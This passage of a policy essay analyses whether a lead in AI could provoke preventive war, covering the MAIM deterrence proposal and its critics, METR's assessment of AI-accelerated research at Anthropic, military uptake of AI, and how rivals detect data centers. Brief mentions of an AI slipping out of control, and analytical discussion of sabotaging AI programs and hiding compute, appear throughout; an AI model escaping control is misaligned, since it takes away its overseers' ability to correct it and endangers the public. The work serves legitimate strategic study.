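States have made such deals. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul kept his country's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid alarming Britain into attacking. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States destroyed 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones, although it could have outbuilt everyone else. Neither limit was permanent. France was at war with Britain again by 1778, and Japan renounced the Washington treaty in 1934. Chadefaux thinks the known cases understate how often states limit themselves, because a state that expects building ships to cause trouble may quietly decide not to build them.

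A similar deal for AI would have to account for what the leader's researchers know, which the leader can't hand back. Chadefaux thinks intangible strengths are less of an obstacle than they seem, because they mostly multiply material ones. Morale, for example, doesn't win wars without weapons. By the same reasoning, limiting chips and data centers could be enough, since know-how alone doesn't train a model. But the limit would have to keep tightening as better algorithms get more out of each chip.

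A sudden jump in power would be harder to handle. Chadefaux's example is a state's first nuclear weapon, which it either has or doesn't have. The rising state may then have to choose between a concession too small to prevent an attack and one so large that it becomes the vulnerable side. If fully automated AI research caused such a jump, the leader might be unable to stop near 23 percent.

The same machines that make a country stronger through AI also make it richer. Chadefaux finds that when wealth and power come from the same source, war can become possible again, especially if the declining state cares more about the future than the rising one does. The rising state then won't give up enough now to make its rival feel safe later. He suggests that the most dangerous case may be a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy, because elected leaders tend to be less patient. That would describe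 China and the United States fairly well, though he warns that nobody can observe how patient a government is.

A leader that weakens itself to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against all the others. It can also face violent opposition at home. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, agreed to further naval limits in 1930. Many army officers and right-wing politicians considered this treason, and a gunman shot him that year.

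### How MAIM would work

Under MAIM, the leader doesn't have to scrap anything, but it keeps its data centers where its rivals can reach them. The lagging state could then damage the program even after it had lost any hope of winning a war. It would not have that option if it could only threaten general war.

Hendrycks and his coauthors describe a series of escalating responses. A worried state would start with spying and covert operations that spoil a training run. If the project continued, the state could move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centers. Finally, it would threaten assets unrelated to AI. The early steps show that the worried state is serious and give the leader a chance to back down.

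Each state would tell the others which projects it considered intolerable. The main example is what Hendrycks and his coauthors call an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. States would build data centers far from cities, so that a strike on one would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. They would also allow some form of inspection at these sites. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) mention checking where chips are and using AI to help with inspections. They also want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing for dominance.

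The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction, under which a state may own as many nuclear weapons as it likes and its rivals threaten to retaliate if it uses them. Under MAIM, rivals instead threaten the development program itself. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon. They call it preemption, though in the terms used here it is preventive.

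In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He says the Cold War didn't become open war because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official policy. The difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether MAIM would work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they aim only to delay a destabilizing project for some years, until states can agree on limits they can verify.

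The Iranian comparison offers only limited encouragement, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists it alongside the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic program and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Of the three countries, only North Korea went on to build a nuclear arsenal, despite the cyberattacks.

### Finding a threshold

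The most detailed criticism comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, sets out seven conditions for deterrence. The leader must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the threshold. The deterring state must be able to monitor the threshold, and both sides must understand where it is. The deterring state must have both the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the leader would gain by going ahead, and the leader must actually respond to such incentives.

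Automated AI research is a poor threshold by these standards. According to MIRI, it comes about as late as a threshold could, when the leader may be very close to a decisive advantage. A foreign government also has to judge from outside how much of the research AI is doing, and that share grows gradually with each new model. A company can reach the threshold without aiming for it, because a model built to be good at programming will usually be better at AI research too. Its developers often can't predict how much better, and they can improve it further after training.

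Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time. They also think, as Delaney does, that vague threats can deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently", but no rival has tested the threat by shutting down the power grid. Courts also enforce laws that depend on vague terms such as "reasonable".

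The comparison with attacks on power grids is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows how bad such an attack would have to be to draw a response, but everyone would notice a blackout across a continent. Automated research might never produce an event that obvious. A cautious leader might stop well short of a vague threshold, but an ambitious one could keep testing it, and each test would make the next step look more normal.

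Whether a lagging state has time to act depends on where in the range of "months to years" the leader's timeline falls. For the threat to work, Barnett and Scher argue, rivals must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project faster than the leader can finish it. Suppose the lagging state needs three months to notice and confirm what is happening, two to decide and one to act. If superintelligence is a year away, the state has six months to spare, but if superintelligence is five months away, the state would act too late for the threat to be of any use.

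Barnett and Scher suggest gaining time by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as arms treaties have reduced fleets and missile forces. But if AIs that can automate research already exist, even a small number of chips might be enough for a quick breakout. States might then have to delete their best models and somehow prove that they kept no copies.

MIRI would move the threshold much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers. Rivals could monitor these activities far more easily. But the leader would lose some of the ordinary benefits of AI, which would give it more reason to resist.

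Monitoring raises another difficulty. Hendrycks and his coauthors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja's essay partly answers this objection by noting that security at most AI labs is so lax that spies can already see a good deal. Deterrence could rely on spying at first and add inspections later. But progress toward superintelligence may be harder to observe than they allow, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues. The leader could also shut the spies out before agreeing to any inspections.

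### Would the leader give in?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the threat would change the leader's behavior even if the leader believed it. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that stopping an AI project leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival wreck it. The state loses the program either way, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

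Whether this objection holds depends partly on what the leader keeps if it stops. Suppose superintelligence would be worth ten times what the project costs. If stopping leaves the leader with nothing, it should continue unless sabotage works more than 90 percent of the time. But suppose stopping lets it keep an ordinary AI industry worth three times the project's cost, which sabotage would also destroy. Then stopping is the better choice if sabotage works more than 60 percent of the time.

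The leader's incentive to stop therefore depends heavily on how much of its AI industry it may keep, which is the main argument against MIRI's early threshold. A ban only on automated research would leave nearly all of that industry in place, but it is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, which is easier to monitor but takes away more of the industry.

MIRI expects sabotage mostly to cause delays. If so, the lagging state would have to threaten more than the AI project. In deterrence theory, this is a move from denial, which means making the forbidden act fail, to punishment, which means making the leader regret the act even if it succeeds. Threats of punishment tend to be more dangerous because they spread the conflict to things both sides value for other reasons.

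Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would help even against a leader determined to continue. That leader would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would leave less for research. Its rivals would also learn its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps", a phrase that seems to include attacks well beyond sabotage. They don't expect any state to go that far.

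In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney focus on whether the lagging state would dare to act. They list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think MAIM plainly lacks four of them: a clear threshold, clear warning that a state is crossing it, clear evidence of who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, including whether a counterattack would work.

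Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the leader can deter sabotage. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China believes that, it may prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen its position by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centers and concealing how advanced its AI is. Wildeford and Delaney consider this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on thresholds and responses.

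Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the list is based on the standards of a different kind of deterrence. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a project because the project is dangerous, so the state doesn't need to survive a first attack or know who launched one. The fear of sabotage can hold a leader back even if the leader would never find out who was responsible.

That is a fair answer to the objection about attribution, but it creates a problem for the rest of the scheme, because the ladder only works as communication if the leader knows who is sending the message and why. If a training run fails for no clear reason, the leader may suspect a bug, a disgruntled employee or the wrong country. The essay's answer to the fear of nuclear retaliation is weaker, since it argues only that norms will change as governments grasp what is at stake. They may, but countries' willingness to retaliate for strikes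 on their own territory probably won't be among the first to change.

The RAND critics also worry that MAIM would make war more likely. Neither side could be sure when the dangerous moment had come, so each would watch the other almost paranoically, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The threat might even speed up the race, because a state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could block the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race would create these dangers even without MAIM, and that MAIM at least offers rules for managing them.

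This disagreement is about whether rivals would sabotage each other anyway. If they would, agreed rules and remote data centers could prevent a good deal of harm, but if they wouldn't, a doctrine that treats large AI projects as a reason to attack might create a new danger. Mazarr thinks neither government yet expects a moment of sudden strategic defeat. *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM can only work if the main decision-makers already believe in it. It also predicts that such a regime would be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would eventually make dangerous projects harder to find and stop.

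### What the leader would get for stopping

A threat to attack a state if it crosses a line implies a promise not to attack if it doesn't. The leader has good reason to doubt that promise, because anything that slows its program helps the lagging state, whether or not the leader has crossed the line. In the war games that Abecassis describes for MIRI, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. A leader that expects to be sabotaged whatever it does has no reason to comply.

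The threshold might also move. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM says that red lines "can evolve over time". That is sensible given how little anyone knows about future AI, but the leader could take it to mean that one concession will lead to a demand for another. A second comment counts the theft of a model as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. So even if the leader stopped at the threshold, its rivals might still steal its work to catch up.

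MAIM itself gives the leader some reassurance that the lagging state will keep its side of the bargain, because the leader could retaliate against the lagging state's data centers. The lagging state has fewer computers, so it would lose a larger share of them if each side destroyed the same number. Barnett and Scher also suggest emergency communication channels, clear ways to de-escalate, and some demonstration that the attacker would target only data centers, not cities. None of this helps much against covert sabotage that the leader can't trace.

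The lagging state would almost certainly have to slow down as well. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but thinks China might limit its AI in return for an American slowdown.

The bargaining model supports him. Suppose the leader stops when the lagging state's chance of winning has fallen to 23 percent, and the lagging state will then catch up within a year, raising its chance back to 50 percent. The leader's own chance is then about to fall from 77 to 50 percent. Fighting before that happens is worth 0.67 to the leader, while the best peace it can expect is worth 0.64, so it would have a reason to attack the rival that had persuaded it to stop.

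A state that went on racing would also undermine its own case for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as self-defense, partly because an uncontrolled AI would endanger every country. China could hardly make that argument while building the same thing. But limits on both sides amount to an arms control agreement, and compliance with such agreements is hard to check. Hendrycks and Khoja welcome an agreement, since they see deterrence as a way to get wary rivals to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

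Barnett and Scher think even a stable truce would not be enough, because two countries that no longer feared each other might still rush toward superintelligence for the money and lose control of it.

### Restraint and resilience instead

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium, which is almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would show restraint in using new AI capabilities, gather as much intelligence as it could on Chinese progress, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make itself hard to hurt by spreading out and protecting its data centers, keeping backups, and preparing the rest of society for AI-driven attacks and accidents.

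His RAND colleague Mueller co-wrote a similar proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It would also discourage attacks by making the AI industry more resilient, without slowing American progress, and it draws on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Both proposals are easier for a leader to accept than MAIM, because neither requires the leader to stop advancing.

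In his plan, Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country control over the others. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make products. He expects the main threat to be a series of smaller dangers, such as terrorists designing a pathogen or an AI slipping out of control, and missile strikes on data centers wouldn't help with those. He accepts that his argument would be weaker if a single profound threshold appeared, or if governments believed one was coming.

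The promise not to attack has the same commitment problem as any other promise, because a lagging state could break it once it became frightened. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for pledges to solve the problem alone, so he adds protection, which doesn't depend on the rival's word. Patell and Guest put more weight on trust. They complain that Hendrycks and Khoja declare trust impossible without considering how a leader might earn it. As a precedent for self-restraint, they cite the United States, which sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces to keep the balance stable when it could have tried harder to gain the ability to win a nuclear war.

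The two camps disagree most directly about protecting data centers. Mazarr argues that nobody will be tempted to attack a protected program. Hendrycks and Khoja see a hidden and heavily protected program as a sign that its owner wants to dominate, and they argue that it takes away the one thing that lets a lagging state feel safe without going to war. In the bargaining model, either view can be right, depending on the size of the shift. If AI will cut the lagging state's chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent, that state has no reason to attack, and protection only prevents mistakes. If the chance will fall to 10 percent, protection removes the milder option of sabotage and leaves general war.

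Protection also takes years to build, much of it in plain view, so the lagging state might attack before it is finished. Closing the routes for copying carries the same danger. During that period, Mazarr's plan would depend mainly on the promises that he thinks are too weak to rely on.

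## How fast an AI lead would turn into military power

A lead in AI changes the bargaining model only when, and only as far as, it changes each state's chance of winning a war. It might lower the lagging state's chance by five percentage points or by 40, and the drop might take one year or ten. Both the size and the timing depend on how fast the leader's AI improves and how fast its armed forces can make use of better AI.

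### How a small lead could widen

AI companies improve their models by adding chips and finding better methods. Finding better methods has depended on how many good researchers a company could hire. Once AI does much of that work, an intelligence explosion could begin. A state a few months ahead would reach this stage first, and would speed up while its rival still worked at the old pace.

Suppose the leader's rate of progress doubles while the lagging state is seven months behind, the average Chinese lag since 2023. Over the next year, the leader will make as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. If the lagging state continues at the old pace, it will then be 19 months of old-pace progress behind. If it doubles its pace seven months after the leader did, it will still be seven months behind, but each of those months will represent twice as much progress.

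Delaney points out that there is no threshold in AI development that gives supremacy to whoever reaches it a week early. The size of the lead matters, and he thinks it could grow very large because chip production and algorithms could both improve many times over.

### The evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models. It also saw forecasts for a future model and interviewed about 15 employees.

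METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep.

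*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but calls this very uncertain. AI cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

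Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and the forecasts. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment about whether the pace of progress is likely to keep rising, which is what a lagging state would most want to know.

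Anthropic has since claimed more than METR measured. On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. The policy includes this threshold partly because of concern about "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power." One way for Anthropic to meet it is to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it achieved without much help from AI, as long as automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

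Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a company might rely on expectations because, by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already over. But Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

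### How much further the acceleration could go

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the pace, a year would bring an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which used to take three years.

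In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses this to estimate how much AI is speeding up researchers. Cotra is at METR but did not work on its assessment. She assumes that discovering better algorithms depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments. Without extra chips, making discoveries three times as fast would then take nine times as much labor. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she suggests that AI must now be speeding researchers up about tenfold, as if they had ten days to work for every day that passes. Anthropic staff informally estimate the speedup at about twelvefold.

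By the same arithmetic, progress at four times the original pace would require algorithms to advance at seven times their original rate. That would take the equivalent of 49 times the original labor, even if discoveries didn't get harder. This need for more labor could slow the acceleration considerably. But AI labor can grow much faster than a human workforce, and Cotra warns that if the speed-ups compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

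Some well-informed people have already underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

These estimates all cover progress on tasks that a computer can grade, such as finding a bug or solving a math problem. War is different because a general gets few chances to try a plan, the enemy adapts to it, and it may be years before anyone agrees on why a battle was won.

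### From a better model to a stronger military

CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over what people read and believe, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and knock-on effects in politics. These would probably take effect at very different speeds. Growth strengthens an army only after the government taxes it and spends the money, which takes years, while losing control of an AI could weaken the leading state almost at once.

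New military capabilities usually depend on slow physical work. If a model designs a much better drone, engineers still have to build prototypes and test them in bad weather and against jamming. Factories need tools and suppliers. Crews need training, and commanders have to work out how the drone changes the way their forces fight together (their doctrine). AI can probably shorten the design work most. It can help with testing through simulations, but it can do less to shorten the time thousands of people need to practice.

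Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig thinks AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. In an interview for OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), he compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues also compare today's use of AI to the early use of electricity, when factories replaced their central engine with an electric one and changed nothing else.

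One worry is that science may advance much faster than military planners expect. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress at today's pace by 2040, before the last of the 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. The navy would have designed its newest submarines to hide from sensors that were long out of date.

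This is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, and it covers only the leader's knowledge, not its equipment. The leader would still have to build the new sensors and spread them across the oceans, but the lagging state could not redesign its submarine fleet quickly either. Slow production protects the lagging state only if it can change its defenses at least as fast as the leader can change its weapons.

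The political scientist Alex Weisiger expects that they usually can. In his 2025 essay for Perry World House, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, he argues that neither better nor faster decisions would give the first state with AGI an easy victory.

Better decisions help less than one might expect because capable enemies avoid being predictable and bold plans are risky. Germany conquered France in 1940 with a famously brilliant deception, but the Allies could have surrounded the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes. An AGI might find the best available plan, but that plan could still fail. A newly deployed system would probably also have blind spots that enemies could find.

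Speed helps less because the other side adapts. In Ukraine, each improvement in drones has led to better jamming or to simple defenses such as netting. Any weapon that works well becomes a target, and with so much firepower on both sides, it is soon destroyed. The leader would have to keep replacing what it lost, so its factories would limit how much its AI could achieve. Weisiger also thinks militaries will get many of the benefits of speed from AI well short of AGI, which would spread the gains over several generations of models.

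He concludes that preventive war over AGI is unlikely if governments share this view. He seems right about the first months after a breakthrough, but his evidence comes mostly from wars in which both sides could adapt at similar speeds. If the leader's AI could design an answer to each new defense in days, while the lagging state's engineers took months, adaptation would no longer keep the two sides even. Production would still slow the leader down, but its weapons would be better suited to the war than its enemy's.

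### Where software is enough

Hacking avoids most of these delays. A model that finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks runs in existing data centers, and the leader can run thousands of copies without building a factory. The model doesn't have to be AGI, since current models can already build complete software exploits. If a new model were much better at hacking than the last, the leader's offensive power could jump within weeks of the end of training.

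Other military uses of AI also need little new hardware. An intelligence agency could use a new model to search satellite images it already collects, and an air force could update the software in its existing drones. But commanders who didn't trust the results would give up some of the advantage.

Weisiger agrees that hacking is where AGI would be most likely to outperform people by a wide margin, but he doubts that hacking could leave an enemy defenseless. Russia has every reason to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine, yet cyberattacks have not disabled the country. Air gaps would also still protect the most important systems. The evidence from Ukraine has limits, because Russia's hackers were people, whose numbers and working hours were finite. According to Pruet and colleagues, one of the main uncertainties is how much cheaper AI will make cyberattacks.

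A lead in hacking might also be easy to lose. Once an attack reveals a weakness, the victim can fix it, and a state seven months behind may soon have a model that finds the same weaknesses in both countries' software. The leader would gain most by using its temporary advantage to achieve something lasting, such as by disabling an enemy's air defenses just before an invasion. China's nuclear weapons would discourage the leader from trying this against China, but perhaps less in a war over Taiwan than in one on the Chinese mainland.

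### Jumps and small steps

The bargaining model gives a rough estimate of how much of the power shift has to come from software for an attack to be rational. Suppose, as in the earlier example with the lower costs, that AI will eventually cut the lagging state's chance of winning from 50 to 10 percent. Suppose also that the software part of this drop happens within a year, and the hardware part in equal steps over five years.

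If software accounts for 10 of the 40 points, the leader can offer the lagging state a peace worth up to about 0.50, more than the 0.40 it would get by attacking. If software accounts for 30 points, the best credible peace is worth only about 0.35, so the lagging state attacks. It attacks whenever software accounts for more than about 23 points. But if the leader can dictate terms, the lagging state always attacks, even if the whole fall comes from hardware, because losing eight points a year is slightly too fast for peace to hold.

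Rapid progress in AI does not by itself cause a shift in military power too large to bargain over. If the main gains need new ships, drones and sensors, the military balance will change in steps. A state seven months behind might even match the leader's model before the leader had used it to build many weapons. The contest would then depend largely on who could manufacture more and adapt faster, and Karl Mueller suspects that Chinese leaders may feel confident in that kind of contest.

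If AI progressed slowly, the leader's military power would also grow in small steps, even if it put each model to military use quickly, because each model would be only a little better than the last and the lagging state could follow. The dangerous combination is rapid progress in AI and a military use that needs little hardware and does lasting damage to the lagging state's defenses. An example would be a model that could break into most of a country's military networks and stay there.

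AI might also shorten these delays. Anthropic names robotics, energy and weapons development as other fields where automated research could upset the balance of power, and it warns that automating AI research alone could make all these threats develop very quickly. If robots could build and staff factories, production would slow the leader much less. METR's evidence doesn't cover this kind of work.

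These delays also affect Delaney's middle range, an AI takeoff of months to years, which is slow enough for China to notice but fast enough to give the leader a decisive lead. China might not detect an advance in AI that took only weeks, but if the resulting weapons took three years to build, it would still have time to respond. If the advance took several years, the same three-year delay would give China more time to copy the leader, and there might be no decisive lead to justify an attack. For weapons that need factories, the danger of an attack therefore comes from faster takeoffs than Delaney's range suggests, while for hacking his range needs little adjustment.

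## Whether the lagging state can see how far the leader has got

Slow weapons production gives a lagging state time to respond only if it knows that the leader has made an advance. Judging from outside, the lagging state may not know whether the leader is trying to get ahead, or it may know that but not how close the leader is to succeeding.

### Hiding the decision

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study a government that can hide its decision to build up its power. In their game, the rising state first chooses whether to invest in a military program that will later shift the balance of power. Its rival looks for evidence of the program, which it may not find, and then decides whether to attack before the balance shifts. If the rival is sure to find the evidence, the threat of attack deters the rising state from investing, and there is no war.

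The one-year example with the lower costs shows roughly how good the lagging state's intelligence has to be. Suppose the two states share the benefits equally as long as the leader holds back, so each gets 0.50. A war now is worth 0.40 to each. If the leader races in secret and succeeds, the lagging state gets half of this year's benefits and a fifth of all later ones, which is worth 0.23 to it and leaves the leader with 0.77. If the lagging state attacks only when it has proof, the leader does better by holding back when its chance of getting caught is above about 73 percent.

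Suppose the chance is only 50 percent. Racing is then worth about 0.59 to the leader on average, so the leader would race if the lagging state waited for proof. The lagging state can work this out, and is no longer reassured when it finds no proof. But if it attacked every time, the leader would get 0.40 whether or not it raced. The leader would then have no reason to fund a secret program, and there would be nothing to attack. Neither state can therefore settle on a predictable policy. In equilibrium, the leader sometimes races, and the lagging state sometimes attacks without proof.

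The lagging state will sometimes attack and sometimes wait only if it values both equally. With these figures, it does so when there is a 37 percent chance that a leader it has not caught is racing. About 63 percent of the attacks it makes without proof would therefore hit a leader that had held back from racing. If the lagging state lost less by attacking, so that an attack was worth 0.45 to it, more than 80 percent of these attacks would hit such a leader.

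Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States attacked partly to stop Iraq's weapons programs, but found afterwards that Iraq was no longer running them.

The game would fit a secret government AI project well. It fits the American companies less well, because China doesn't have to guess whether they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold points out in AI Frontiers that all the major ones have declared this as their goal.

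### Hiding the progress

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, assume that everyone knows about the program but not when it will succeed, and that it has some chance of succeeding each year. With the figures from the one-year example, their condition for war implies that the lagging state should attack once the chance of a breakthrough in the coming year is above one in three. This threshold is lower than the two-thirds for a shift that would happen this year or never, because the danger returns every year. If the leader can dictate terms after the breakthrough, the threshold is one in six in both cases.

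The leader's chance of succeeding in a given year usually rises as its program advances. Suppose it is 10 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth, and that the leader offers the most generous terms it can. The lagging state would rather put off the costs of war, so it waits three years and attacks in the fourth. By then there is about a 50 percent chance that the leader has already succeeded.

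Bas and Coe think something like this happened to the United States before it lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons. In June 1946, President Truman wrote himself a note about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. He did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Other historians attribute his inaction to moral doubts or to how unprepared the United States was for war. Bas and Coe find some evidence that American officials also expected the Soviet program to take much longer than it did.

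A leader can exploit this kind of waiting by concealing its progress. A lagging state that could watch every step would attack just before the leader succeeded, when the shift in power was certain to come. If it sees nothing, it has to spread its estimate of when the shift will come over many years, and perhaps no single year will look dangerous enough to justify a war.

The leader's own statements help very little, because any government that feared an attack would claim that its progress was slow. Inspections are harder to fake, but Bas and Coe expect a state to welcome them mainly when its progress really is slow. AI companies, by contrast, have a reason to exaggerate their progress, because bold claims about AGI attract investment, as Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A Chinese analyst reading American announcements therefore has to allow for exaggeration by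 the companies and possibly for understatement by the government.

The leader's AI program is in one way harder to judge than the Soviet nuclear program was, because the Americans watching the Soviets had already built a bomb and knew what steps remained. A state behind in AI is watching a program more advanced than its own, so it may not recognize the last step before a breakthrough.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, let the rising state decide whether to invest in its program, a choice it lacks in the 2012 model. Its rival gets imperfect intelligence about both its efforts and its progress. Unless the two reach a deal, the rival again waits until success seems imminent. The outcome then depends largely on luck in when the program advances and when the rival finds out. It can be a surprise success, a crisis over suspected progress, or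 a mistaken preventive war. Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring may encourage a state to start a program. One possible reason is that a rival that trusts its intelligence can wait longer, and the program may happen to succeed in the meantime.

### Acting on a warning

Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that an American lab is near a breakthrough. They watch for a warning sign, such as the lab suddenly shifting most of its computing power from customers to research. The sign appears 80 percent of the time if a breakthrough is near and 20 percent of the time if it isn't.

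In 100 situations like this, a breakthrough is near in 20, and the sign appears in 16 of those. It also appears in 16 of the other 80. So when the sign appears, the chance that a breakthrough is near is 50 percent, and half of all attacks prompted by it would hit a program that was not close. If the sign doesn't appear, the chance falls to about 6 percent.

Suppose also that a breakthrough would cause the full 40-point fall in China's chance of winning a war, that each side would lose a tenth of the stakes by fighting, and that the danger will pass if the analysts are wrong. If the United States would offer generous terms afterwards, China should attack only when it puts the chance that the analysts are right above two-thirds. One warning is not enough, but a second, independent warning of the same quality would raise the chance to 80 percent. China would then rationally start a war that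 it would not have started without the intelligence, and one in five such attacks would be a mistake.

If the United States can dictate terms, better intelligence instead makes China less likely to attack. The threshold for attacking is then a one-in-six chance that the breakthrough is near. The analysts' starting estimate is 20 percent, so with no intelligence China would attack in all 100 situations. With one warning sign to watch for, it would attack in 32 and wait in 68, including four in which the breakthrough was near.

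In practice, warnings are seldom independent. Two reports based on the same satellite pictures or the same informant can be wrong for the same reason, so analysts who count them as separate evidence will be too confident.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centers are the easiest part of an AI program to find. Epoch AI estimates their size from permits, its knowledge of how companies build them, and satellite images like those of Horinger. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists treats the images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own.

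*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international agreements on AI, reports that Epoch AI has located sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. An intelligence agency could probably locate more, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites that it can confirm from public sources, and an agency has many other sources. The survey concludes that sites with the capacity of 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable, mainly by satellite, and that their cooling equipment reveals them. Smaller sites are much harder to pick out. The survey cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 facilities that can draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s.

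In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 megawatts, which are less likely to attract reports, could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

Electricity use is another clue. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is hard to hide on a public grid. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a determined government might generate the power secretly. Chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year as they did the year before. At that rate, the same computing power would need only about 32 megawatts after three years.

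Outsiders can use sales figures to estimate how many chips a country has, and they can test any model that a company releases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists suppliers' records, infrared images, news reports and social media posts as sources. It suggests checking whether a company's explanation for its computing is plausible. A company that claimed to be spending $1 billion on weather simulations, for example, would deserve a closer look.

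### Could the leader hide a large site?

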